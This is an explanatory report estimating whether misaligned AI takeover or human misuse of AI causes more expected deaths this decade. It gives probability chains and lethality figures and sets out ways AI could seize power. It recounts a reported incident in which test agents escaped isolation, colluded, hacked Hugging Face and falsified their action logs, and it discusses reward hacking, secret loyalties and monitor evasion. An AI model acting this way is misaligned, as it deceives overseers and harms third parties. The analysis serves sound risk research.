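# Whether AI takeover or human misuse of AI accounts for more expected deaths in the next decade

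## The claim, and what counts as takeover and as misuse

Artificial intelligence could contribute to mass death in two broad ways, which researchers usually distinguish by who is behind the harm. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do great harm. For example, a terrorist group might get an AI system's help in making a pathogen, a government might fight a war with it, or a small faction might use it to seize a state. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and would reject. In the extreme case, AI takeover, misaligned systems seize effectively all power from humans, with no human group directing them. Whether takeover or misuse accounts for more expected deaths over the next ten years depends on how likely each is, how many people each would kill, and where the line between them is drawn.

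In 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on keeping potentially misaligned AI systems under control, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at "like 35%" and called takeover "the main mechanism that causes me to expect massive human fatalities". He was replying to a commenter who had asked how likely human extinction was in that period. The exchange appeared under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post reporting the views of 59 people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). For what would happen after a takeover, Shlegeris pointed to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, with whom he mostly agreed. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that around half of the people now alive would die, on average, if misaligned AIs took over.

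Neither number has much support. Shlegeris gave no argument for the 35% in his comment, and Greenblatt describes his own notes as low-effort and their topic as very speculative. But together the two numbers make a claim definite enough to check against the alternatives.

### The arithmetic

The expected deaths from an event are the probability that it happens, multiplied by the average number of people it would kill if it did. It helps to split that number in two:

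expected deaths = probability × lethality × world population

Lethality is the average share of the world's population that would die if the event happened. With a population of about 8.3 billion, Shlegeris's claim comes to about 1.45 billion expected deaths (0.35 × 0.5 × 8.3 billion).

The figure of 1.45 billion expected deaths is a probability-weighted average, not a prediction. It assumes a 65% chance of no takeover and a 35% chance of a takeover that kills 4.15 billion people on average, with outcomes ranging from human extinction to comparatively few deaths. At 50% lethality, each percentage point of takeover probability adds about 41.5 million expected deaths. Both figures are useful only for comparison.

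For takeover to dominate, it must account for more expected deaths than the three main human-driven sources of mass death combined: AI-assisted biological attacks, war between great powers, and seizures of power by people using AI. "Main mechanism" could also mean only that takeover accounts for more expected deaths than each of the others singly, but that reading is too easy to satisfy. If each human source accounted for 500 million expected deaths, takeover at 1.45 billion would exceed every one of them, yet the three together would account for more, at 1.5 billion.

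On Shlegeris's numbers, the human sources would together have to kill 17.5% of the world's population in expectation to match takeover. An attack that would kill a tenth of humanity could not reach that alone even if it were certain to happen, since it would contribute only 830 million expected deaths. A war that would kill 30% of humanity would need a probability of about 58%. The threshold falls in proportion to the takeover estimate. Someone who thinks takeover is ten times less likely than Shlegeris does, at 3.5%, gets 145 million expected deaths from it, and the same war would then match takeover at a probability of just under 6%.

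The ten years in Shlegeris's estimate apply to the takeover, so some of the deaths could come after the decade ends. Greenblatt uses "death" broadly. He includes changes that AIs might make to people without their informed consent, if those changes turned someone into an extremely different person or left them in a state they would consider as bad as dying. Estimates of deaths from wars and pandemics include nothing similar, but he considers such outcomes unlikely, so they probably add little to the total.

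### Deaths, and not control

Shlegeris's claim is about deaths, while much of the writing on AI risk is about whether humans keep control of their future, and the two are easily confused. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. The mean is close to Shlegeris's 35% but measures something different, because the question covers more than seventy years, names no cause, and includes permanent disempowerment without mass killing. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

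Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether the expected toll of a takeover is 25% of humanity or 90%, because in either case humans have lost power and the long-run future is probably much worse. But the difference matters greatly when counting deaths. If the probability of takeover is 35%, the lower figure gives about 730 million expected deaths and the higher one about 2.6 billion.

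Similarly, a small group that used AI to gain permanent control of the world might kill relatively few people and still do terrible and lasting damage. This may partly explain why 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort to go into AI-enabled human takeover, while the group leaned very slightly towards less effort on misaligned takeover. That result does not contradict Shlegeris, because the organisers asked where additional effort should go, and a risk that causes fewer expected deaths can still deserve more of it. One respondent explained that their answers were mainly about which problems seemed most neglected.

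### Whose ends the harm serves

A sum of expected deaths must count each death only once. An engineered pandemic and a takeover could both happen in the same decade, but the sum is wrong if it counts one catastrophe as both a biological attack and a takeover. Existing lists of AI risks don't necessarily avoid this double counting. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how AI might lead to very bad outcomes, includes misuse, loss of control and concentration of power among its families of scenarios, and openly presents them as overlapping. That is sensible for a list of things to worry about, but adding up deaths requires categories that don't overlap.

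Katja Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, drew the usual line by asking who wanted the bad outcome or, in the words of her subtitle, "whose values are manifest?" In misuse, the people involved wanted it; in misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not; and in an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. An AI can want something in this sense without having feelings, as long as its behaviour steers reliably towards some result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks similarly, by who or what bears primary responsibility, and adds that in misuse the AI may be working exactly as its designers intended.

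Grace sets out the scheme to question it. She imagines a businessman, Bob, who can save his struggling firm by buying an AI system that plans business strategy. Bob suspects that if everyone does the same, such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually use the universe's resources to keep 21st-century companies nominally thriving. This looks like misalignment, because the strange values that win out belong to the AIs. It also looks like misuse, because people like Bob chose the outcome knowingly, and like an accident, because legislators may have blundered by leaving the choice to Bob. Grace thinks this is a natural way for the future to go wrong in an economy.

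Her objection is a good one, but it has less force over ten years than over several hundred. Over centuries, Bob can ignore the harm because it falls on other people long after he is dead, but a takeover that kills half of humanity within his lifetime is quite likely to kill him too. The objection still applies to a developer who releases a powerful system while believing there is a real chance it will seize power. That developer knowingly accepts the risk but does not aim at the result, and it seems right not to count such recklessness as misuse. Otherwise almost every takeover would count as misuse, because somebody always chose to build the system, and comparing the two categories would be meaningless.

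Critch and Tsimerman (2025) propose a more formal scheme in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They sort omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, into five categories, checked in order: events without an intent to kill, then events where a state, an institution, an individual or an AI had that intent. Each event goes into the first category that fits, so none appears twice. They also borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which the whole toll counts as intentional if someone sets out to kill a few people and almost everyone dies as a result. In one of their scenarios, governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses certain lines. The retaliation escalates until nearly everyone is dead, and political leaders find that they cannot easily stop it. Critch and Tsimerman place this event under states,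 even though machines do the killing.

The scheme has one serious flaw for present purposes, because it classifies deaths by the intent to kill when the intention that matters is the intention to take power. In Greenblatt's account, a large share of the deaths after a takeover would be unintended. AIs with effectively all power would expand their industry, perhaps damaging the oceans or the biosphere, and people would die as a by-product. He roughly estimates that, after a takeover, this alone would kill about 30% of humanity in expectation. Applying Critch and Tsimerman's first question literally would mean classing those deaths as unintentional and removing them from the AI column. At a 35% chance of takeover, that would remove some 870 million expected deaths, well over half the total.

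In the rest of this report, a death therefore counts as a takeover death if it results from misaligned AI systems gaining power, or trying to gain it, for their own ends, whether or not those ends include anyone's death. It falls into one of the human categories if it results from what people set out to do to other people, whatever part machines play. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes a related distinction, treating the intent behind a risk and the entity it comes from (humans, AI or a combination) as separate dimensions.

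Some deaths therefore count as neither takeover nor misuse. In Critch and Tsimerman's example of unintentional omnicide, robots win legal rights, come to outnumber human workers and voters, and find solar panels more profitable than farmland, until most people starve without anyone having seized anything. Greenblatt's definition of takeover likewise excludes power that AIs acquire through payment or trade with humans, so long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. Losing power slowly and lawfully in this way could be as deadly as any takeover, but counting it as takeover would inflate Shlegeris's side of the comparison.

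### Hard cases

Most of the difficulty in distinguishing takeover from misuse comes from events in which the parties that start the killing, control the AI and benefit are not all the same. Five such events show how much the classification can depend on the rule chosen.

| Event | Who controls the AI as people die | Who meant people to die | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI releases a pathogen | No human | The AI | Takeover |
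| A person orders an AI to destroy humanity, then loses control of it | No human | The person | Misuse |
| A state goes to war to stop a rival's AI project | The states at war, if they use AI at all | The states at war | War |
| An AI secretly loyal to one executive seizes power for that person | The executive | The executive, or no one | Human power grab |
| A takeover attempt fails and kills millions | No human | The AI, or no one | Takeover |

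A pathogen released by a rogue AI is the easiest case to classify, but probably also the easiest to get wrong in practice. The deaths count as takeover because they serve the AI's ends, even though the weapon is biological. Greenblatt notes that having many rogue AIs would make it more likely that one of them stood to gain from mass deaths, and he gives a pandemic as the example. The temptation to count by weapon is strong because people who assess AI and biological weapons mostly have a human attacker in mind. Chin, for instance, characterises chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as intentional harm by humans. If, purely for illustration, a fifth of all takeover deaths came from pathogens, counting by weapon would move about 290 million expected deaths from takeover to biological attack and narrow the gap between them by twice that amount.

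The same rule can also lower the takeover count. Critch and Tsimerman describe a robotics company, caught up in a global conflict between such companies and governments, that uses robots to help build a laboratory, sends out drones carrying lethal pathogens, and keeps a vaccine for its own staff. Most of humanity dies. The purpose was human throughout, so all the deaths count on the human side. They can be listed under biological attack or another human heading without affecting the test of dominance, provided that they are counted only once.

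A case in which a person orders an AI to destroy humanity is harder to classify. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly consist of telling it to do something autonomously. After that, he says, misuse will look much like misalignment, and the initial instruction will be the only clear difference. If so, the definitions classify the case differently. Greenblatt's covers AIs that egregiously violate their developers' intentions and that no other human group controls. An AI that is carrying out an omnicidal order after its user has lost control of it fits that description fairly well, provided that it seizes power along the way. Critch and Tsimerman would blame the individual who gave the order.

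If a person orders an AI to kill everyone and then loses the ability to call it off, the deaths should still count as misuse, because the AI is carrying out that person's purpose. But the doctrine of transferred intent should not extend to deaths the AI causes in pursuit of different goals. If a criminal tells an AI to poison a city's water, and the system goes on to seize power worldwide for its own reasons, the people poisoned in that city are victims of misuse. The billions who die later are victims of takeover, even though a crime set it off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions cascades of this sort, in which misuse enables misalignment. Splitting the toll is untidy, but otherwise billions of takeover deaths would be counted as misuse because of one much smaller crime.

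Deaths in a war to stop a rival's AI project count as war deaths and belong on the human side of the comparison, because people decide on the killing. This holds even though the war would not have happened without AI, and even if the governments are fighting because they fear a takeover. Such a war need not involve misuse, since a state could bomb a data centre without using any AI. The deaths count under AI instead if a misaligned AI provokes the war to weaken everyone who might resist it. Soldiers on both sides would still intend to kill, so a mechanical reading of Critch and Tsimerman's ordering would assign the deaths to states. But they place under AI a scenario in which much of humanity dies in a war between people who accept two AI systems as their government and people who do not. The assignment therefore depends on whose bid for power the war serves. This might be very difficult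 to establish, and an AI with any skill at provocation would presumably try to hide its role.

An AI with a secret loyalty can be hard to distinguish from a misaligned one from outside. It might seem to serve its company and users while working for a single executive, and eventually seize a state on that person's behalf. It would deceive nearly everyone, including most of the people who built it. Greenblatt's definition excludes this case because the AI serves a human, so its victims count under human power grabs. If the AI only pretended to be loyal and abandoned the executive once it no longer needed them, the deaths that followed would count under takeover.

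This case also shows that the columns are not independent. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the view that misaligned general AI poses catastrophic risks. They also hold that aligned general AI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. The extreme example is an AI that does exactly what one ambitious person wants. Work that makes systems more obedient may remove deaths from the takeover column but move some of them to another.

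Multiplying a probability of takeover by a death rate gives a meaningful estimate only if both use the same definition of takeover. Shlegeris did not define takeover in his comment, though his pointing to Greenblatt suggests he had something close to Greenblatt's definition in mind. Suppose that five of his 35 percentage points were for secretly loyal systems. Moving them to the power-grab term would cut the takeover term by about 208 million expected deaths, to roughly 1.25 billion. It would not add 208 million to the power-grab term, because Greenblatt's 50% death rate is an estimate for AIs that no human controls. If human usurpers killed 5% of the world's population on average, a figure chosen only for illustration, those five points would add about 21 million.

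Shlegeris's product undercounts takeover deaths only when attempts fail, because a takeover by definition succeeds. Greenblatt does include the victims of failed attempts, but only if a later takeover succeeds. If an AI tries to seize power, kills ten million people and is the last to try, the 1.45 billion excludes its victims. They did not die of misuse, so they belong with takeover. The correction is usually modest. A 20% chance of a failed attempt on that scale adds two million expected deaths, far fewer than a percentage point of takeover probability adds. Exceeding the effect of a percentage point would take something like a 10% chance of a failed attempt that killed 500 million people, which adds 50 million expected deaths. The correction matters most to someone who thinks that AIs will probably try to take over and probably lose, since failed attempts could then account for much of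 the takeover total.

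## How likely a takeover is within ten years

Shlegeris's 35% combines the chances of several events. For misaligned AI to take over by 2036, somebody has to build AI strong enough to have a real chance of seizing power, that AI has to be misaligned, it has to try, and the attempt has to succeed. The philosopher Leonard Dung uses a similar chain to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He counts an AI as capable only if its attempt would succeed, so the last step is true by definition. Over ten years, it makes more sense to keep success as a separate step, because an AI might try before it is strong enough to win.

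### The chain of steps

Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and the product of all four is the probability of takeover. The figures in this table are only illustrations.

| Step | Higher view | Lower view |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AI strong enough to have a real chance | 85% | 50% |
| That AI is misaligned | 65% | 35% |
| It tries to take power | 80% | 40% |
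| It succeeds | 80% | 45% |
| All four | 35% | 3% |

Multiplying the estimates gives 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.35 for the higher view and 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.03 for the lower. The lower result is about one-eleventh of the higher, even though none of the lower estimates is extreme. Someone who holds them thinks sufficiently strong AI is as likely as not within the decade, and would give an AI that tried to take over slightly worse than even odds of succeeding.

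Chains like this can also produce estimates that are far too low, because the steps tend to be correlated. Suppose that two kinds of world are equally likely. In the first, AI progress is fast and developers barely understand their systems, and the four steps have probabilities of 80%, 60%, 70% and 75%. In the second, progress is slow and alignment turns out to be easy, and the probabilities are 20%, 10%, 10% and 15%. Averaging the two worlds separately for each step gives the lower column of the table and a risk of 3%. But the chance of takeover is about 25% in the first world and almost nothing in the second, which averages to nearly 13%. The lower estimate ignores the fact that a world in which strong AI has arrived is probably the fast one, where the later steps are also more likely.

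The speed that brings strong AI sooner may also make misalignment more likely. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, in August 2026, Greenblatt described how AI systems might come to do most AI research. Their successors would then improve quickly while the human staff understood less and less of the training. Traits can also pass between generations of models, because companies train new models on data from old ones. Greenblatt's example is a Google DeepMind model that kept producing despairing text about its own failures. The tendency survived even when researchers removed every visible example of it from the data.

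A chain of probabilities can also leave out ways a takeover could happen. If it gives a 3% risk for one developer's AI, the combined risk from five such developers would be about 14%, provided the risks were independent. Greenblatt thinks that if a takeover happens, it will quite likely be for a reason he and Patel never discussed.

But dependence between steps can also lower the risk. Patel expects AI systems to cause smaller disasters first, killing perhaps a thousand people, after which society might insist on a solution before going further. Greenblatt grants that this could happen, but worries that governments in a geopolitical race would carry on regardless, or that companies would suppress the visible incidents without fixing the cause.

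### What individuals estimate

Greenblatt told Patel that the chance of takeover by 2040, more than thirteen years away, was "around 35 or 40%". If the risk were constant over time, that would be about 30% over ten years. But on his most likely timeline, the situation becomes very dangerous in about three years, so he probably places much of the risk early. His estimate is therefore close to Shlegeris's. Since they are colleagues, their agreement shouldn't count as independent evidence.

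In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). Greenblatt thinks only about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. On that assumption, a 10% chance of extinction would require a 40% chance of takeover, if takeover were the only cause. If takeover almost always led to extinction, the required chance would be little more than 10%. Hubinger's estimate could also include people using AI to kill everyone, so it doesn't imply a particular probability of takeover.

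Other well-known estimates are even harder to use. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neither estimate states a period, and Amodei's doesn't define the event. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave no number. He expects humans to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says most people could then die.

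In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, moved his AI forecasts to earlier dates. These included his median date for an AI that automates coding, which had been late 2029. That date is a forecast of capability, so it bears only on the first step in the chain leading to a takeover.

Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, are at the low end. In a 2026 survey, their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, by any route, was 0.1% by 2030 and 0.88% by 2050. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post, shows how much an overall estimate can depend on how someone uses figures like these. It works through 11 claims that would each avert disaster if true, and multiplies the results. In a year, the result of this calculation rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, but the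 overall estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%. The old method cut the calculated risk more than tenfold to allow for bias and outside opinion. The new one is a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% on the calculated risk. The old discount was about as large as the gap between the two columns of the table above, so two estimates could differ by that much without any disagreement about AI.

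Some of the spread in estimates comes from uncertainty about how much people will do to prevent a takeover. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of takeover at 7% if there is a serious, well-supported effort to prevent one and 75% if there is almost none. A single figure such as 35% averages over these scenarios, so it could change a great deal if governments or companies changed course.

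### The evidence for a high estimate

People who think a takeover is likely have their best evidence for the first step, the arrival of sufficiently strong AI in time. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. By August, his median was 2030 or 2031 for full automation and about 2033 for AI that outperforms humans at every job. Those dates would leave several years of the decade in which a takeover could happen.

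Greenblatt expects the second milestone to follow the first quickly because much AI research gives results that a computer can check. A system can practise on small versions of the work, such as training a tiny model faster, and the improvements then help produce a better system. His median guess is that this loop would compress four or five years of progress into one. Patel doubted this before their conversation because he thought limits on computing power and data from human experts would slow progress. Afterwards he was more inclined to expect a large acceleration, but still unsure about five years in one. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* mentions a related doubt, that limited training data may make it easier for AI to reach the human level than to improve beyond it.

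Greenblatt's dates have moved both ways. In February 2025 he gave full automation a 25% chance within four years. He then moved away from that view, and his 2026 increase partly restored it. He calls his guesses unstable. The superforecasters have a worse problem. They gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it reached that level that month. This is a good reason not to defer to them on how soon strong AI will arrive, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about takeover.

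The evidence that such AI would be misaligned, and would try to take power, is harder to interpret. Much of it concerns reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the intended task. The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for the evaluation organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

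The agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they attacked largely to learn how the scoring worked. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They also experimented with falsifying records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that OpenAI noticed on 19 July, after other agents had gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters.

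This should raise anyone's estimate of how likely AI systems are to cooperate against their developers' wishes without being told to, but it is weaker evidence that they would try to seize power. The agents were deceiving an automated scorer, and none is known to have wanted anything beyond the test. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also records that at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nonetheless wrote, in a passage quoted by Platformer, that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her view of how far the behaviour has come, not an estimate that takeover is 50% likely.

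### Bounded misalignment

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, of Harvard and OpenAI, argues that current failures are of a less dangerous kind, which he calls "bounded misalignment". A model might follow the letter of an instruction but miss its point, or pursue a task so single-mindedly that it ignores limits any user would take for granted. The failure is still related to the task, and the model is not pretending to do the task while covertly pursuing an unrelated goal.

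If that is right, the third step of the chain is less likely, because a system without a goal of its own has less reason to seek power. The fourth is also less likely, because developers can use one AI to monitor another, and two systems with different instructions have no shared agenda to collude on. Any one monitor might miss a problem, but adding more would improve the chance of catching it. Barak adds that present models are capable enough to scheme. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with reasoning whose summary alone ran to 125 pages, so it could carry out a long plan.

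*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, written before the 2026 incidents, similarly argues that models at that time could not hide scheming in their written reasoning, and that nobody had observed them scheming to take over the world. Patel points to Anthropic's alignment audits, in which misbehaviour has declined overall, though not steadily, even as reinforcement learning (training by rewarding results) has taken up more of the computing budget. Greenblatt regards this as real but limited evidence, since models probably recognise most of the tests as tests. He had expected misbehaviour to become rarer and the worst cases more severe, and thinks this is roughly what happened until misbehaviour recently became more frequent, which he had not expected.

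Barak leaves open whether the bound will hold. He says that scheming could emerge in more capable models, but that careful monitoring throughout training should reveal it. He also expects misalignment either to shrink or to grow once AI does AI research, and is optimistic, but not certain, that developers can make it shrink.

His critics can accept most of his description of current models and still dispute whether the boundedness will last. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the models' misbehaviour to poor training incentives on tasks that are hard to check, rather than to coherent goals or deliberate sabotage. It still holds that the misbehaviour would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls most current models pretty well aligned but says he is still very worried about future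 ones.

In Greenblatt's account to Patel, an AI that cares only about its score has a goal closely related to its task, but there is no limit on what it might do to secure that score. It might take control away from people so that they can't lower the score later or retrain it. Patel asked why such an AI wouldn't simply break into its developer's servers, give itself full marks and stop. Greenblatt replied that developers would secure the servers and train against that particular trick, which might favour systems that plan further ahead. Once taking over was easy, it might also be more reliable than any smaller cheat. Patel remained unconvinced that takeover was very likely, understandably, since the argument requires score-seeking to generalise from tests to the whole world and a very large number of systems to join in.

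The Hugging Face incident came to light after Barak's essay appeared on 13 July. It fits his claim about goals quite well, because the agents were still trying to score well on the test. It fits his argument about monitoring less well, because agents that had different tasks, and that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a common interest and cooperated. A monitor whose only job is to report misconduct might not share that interest, so the case isn't decisive. But the investigators relied on an OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts, and Platformer reports that they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

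### Whether an AI would fight, and win

A misaligned AI might prefer bargaining to fighting. One critic of Dung's argument says that war is usually more destructive and riskier than trade, and that in standard economic models of war, even parties whose interests don't overlap at all are expected to settle. Another commenter replied that the two sides could misjudge their chances. If the AI expects to win with 99% probability and humans put their own chances at 50%, each will demand more than the other will give. Humans would also have little reason to trust an AI's promise not to dispossess them once it was stronger. The critic considers war plausible, with a chance above 10%, but not the default outcome. This seems a fair reason to put the probability of the third step well below 100%, since power that an AI gains through trade does not count as takeover.

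Greenblatt says the main disagreement about whether a takeover attempt would succeed is how much intelligence alone helps. In *the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, an interview from February 2025, the routes he describes include inventing weapons far beyond human technology and manipulating people into acting against their own interests, though he isn't sure the second is possible. A third route, which needs less intelligence, is for an AI to escape, build its own industry, and then kill most people. The AI would still need robots or human helpers to run that industry, and he had not worked out how quickly enough robots could be built. An AI that arrives in 2035 may have too little time to do this within the decade, even if it would eventually win.

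### How low the probability can go

The table below assumes 50% lethality. Its last column shows how likely a human-driven event that kills a tenth of humanity would have to be to match takeover in expected deaths, if it were the only source of human-driven deaths.

| Probability of takeover | Expected deaths | Break-even probability of the human-driven event |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.45 billion | None, even at 100% |
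| 10% | 415 million | 50% |
| 3% | 125 million | 15% |
| 1% | 42 million | 5% |
| 0.1% | 4 million | 0.5% |

So the claim that takeover accounts for more expected deaths doesn't require a takeover probability near 35%. At 10%, only someone who thinks a human-driven catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity is about as likely as not would reject it. At 3%, the figure from the lower column of the chain, the claim is open to serious dispute, because biological attacks, war and power grabs would need a combined chance of only 15% of killing that many people to match takeover. At 1%, the claim is weak, because three separate human-driven events, each with a chance of less than 2% and each killing a tenth of humanity, would match takeover.

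## How many people a takeover would kill, and how soon

The break-even probabilities in the table above assume that a takeover would kill half of humanity on average. Greenblatt reached that figure in his notes for Redwood Research by estimating three causes of death separately. AIs might kill people to seize or keep power. Once in power, they might expand their industry until the Earth could no longer support human life. They might also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

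### How Greenblatt gets to 50%

In Greenblatt's estimate, the AIs' industry would cause more deaths than any other part of a takeover. He thinks it would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans, if the AIs had no reason to keep humans alive. His estimate therefore depends on how likely the AIs are to have such a reason, and whether it would be strong enough for them to spare people.

He gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motivation would not be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that AIs have the motivation and that it is enough (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). He is then a little more optimistic, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that AIs would care much more than slightly, and because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industry kills a large share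 of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The expected toll is about 30% of humanity, with 15 percentage points from extinction, about 7 from other cases with a high toll, and perhaps another 7 from cases with a lower toll.

He thinks it much less likely that an AI would actively want to kill people. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so training could give a system some odd preference about what happens to them. But an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific than the fate of the humans now alive. He puts the chance of many deaths from this cause at 8%, including a 4% chance of extinction.

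The seizure of power could kill most people or almost nobody. Weaker AIs would probably kill more, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. Greenblatt guesses that it would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction, provided that industry does not cause extinction anyway.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Expected share of humanity killed |
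|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% |
| A motive to kill | 4% | about 7% |
| The seizure of power | 5% | 25% |
| All three | about 25% | about 50% |

Greenblatt doesn't give an expected share of people who would die because of an AI's motive to kill. The 7% is calculated by assuming that three-quarters of all people die when a takeover causes many deaths but not extinction.

If the three causes are independent, their survival rates multiply: 0.70 × 0.93 × 0.75 ≈ 0.49, so about 51% of people die. Adding the three shares would give 62%, but would count some people twice, such as those who die in the seizure and would otherwise have died when the oceans boil. The chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78, which makes extinction about 22% likely, close to Greenblatt's 25%. He adds a 25% chance of extinction to a 35% toll in the remaining three-quarters of cases,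 and also gets about 51% of people dying.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are guesses, and Greenblatt has since changed one of them. In a comment under the Redwood Research post, he raised the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and the chance that it causes something close to extinction to about 25%. If everything else stays the same, the expected toll of a takeover rises to about 57% of humanity. With a 35% chance of takeover, expected deaths rise from 1.45 billion to 1.66 billion.

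### The cost of keeping people alive

The main argument against near-certain extinction is that a powerful AI could spare humans while giving up almost none of its resources. An AI that wanted to use as much of the universe as possible would lose something by waiting, because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep moving out of reach. But Greenblatt thinks that moving people into shelters before industry ruined the planet would probably delay the AI's spread into space by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. With that delay, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It would lose more by leaving the Earth intact, but probably still less than a billionth. Paul Christiano similarly guesses between a billionth and a trillionth.

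Keeping people alive would take so few of the AI's resources that even a very weak reason to do it could be enough. The AI might care slightly about humans because it learned from human writing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this to the way people probably wouldn't want to let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out. The AI might also keep people alive in exchange for something it wants. It could one day meet aliens who value living humans and would trade for their survival, or it could engage in acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate still cooperate because each predicts what the other will do. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of his optimism to trade and about 40% to the AI's own preferences.

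In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects a cruder version of the argument, that AIs would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system has so much else to use. He says an AI collecting all of the Sun's light would have to give up about one part in 2.2 billion of it to keep the Earth lit. That is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and Arnault has no reason to hand it over. Humans couldn't count on buying the sunlight either, since the AI might get more from using it than from anything they could offer. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* makes the same point by noting that most people don't spare the trivial amount of sugar that would keep the nearest anthill well fed.

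Greenblatt could accept nearly all of this, because he too thinks that an AI with no motive to keep humans alive would let everyone die. The dispute is about what a slight motive would do. One commenter on his notes imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans in it, all else being equal, but still prefer one more galaxy to the humans. Greenblatt replied that by a slight motive he meant a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, however large that share is in absolute terms. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The commenter thought this described humans well but was a poor model of a system trained by reinforcement learning.

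Nobody can currently test which kind of preference an AI capable of taking over would have, and the expected death toll depends heavily on it. Another reader gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AIs would have even a slight reason to spare people. With Greenblatt's other figures unchanged, that would raise the expected share of people killed in a takeover to above 90%. At a 35% chance of takeover, this amounts to about 2.7 billion expected deaths.

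An AI with a slight motive to spare humans might still not act on it. If waiting a month would lose it more than a millionth of what it wants, it might refuse to wait, though Greenblatt notes that such an impatient AI would also be less interested in a long campaign for power and more willing to accept a deal. Competition seems a more serious problem. If several AIs were racing to expand, saving a few days might gain them nothing as a group but could give one of them a much larger share. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI might also simply neglect to spare people. Human organisations rarely do small favours unrelated to their main work, even when these take little effort, though Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better placed to do them.

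### Almost nobody or almost everybody

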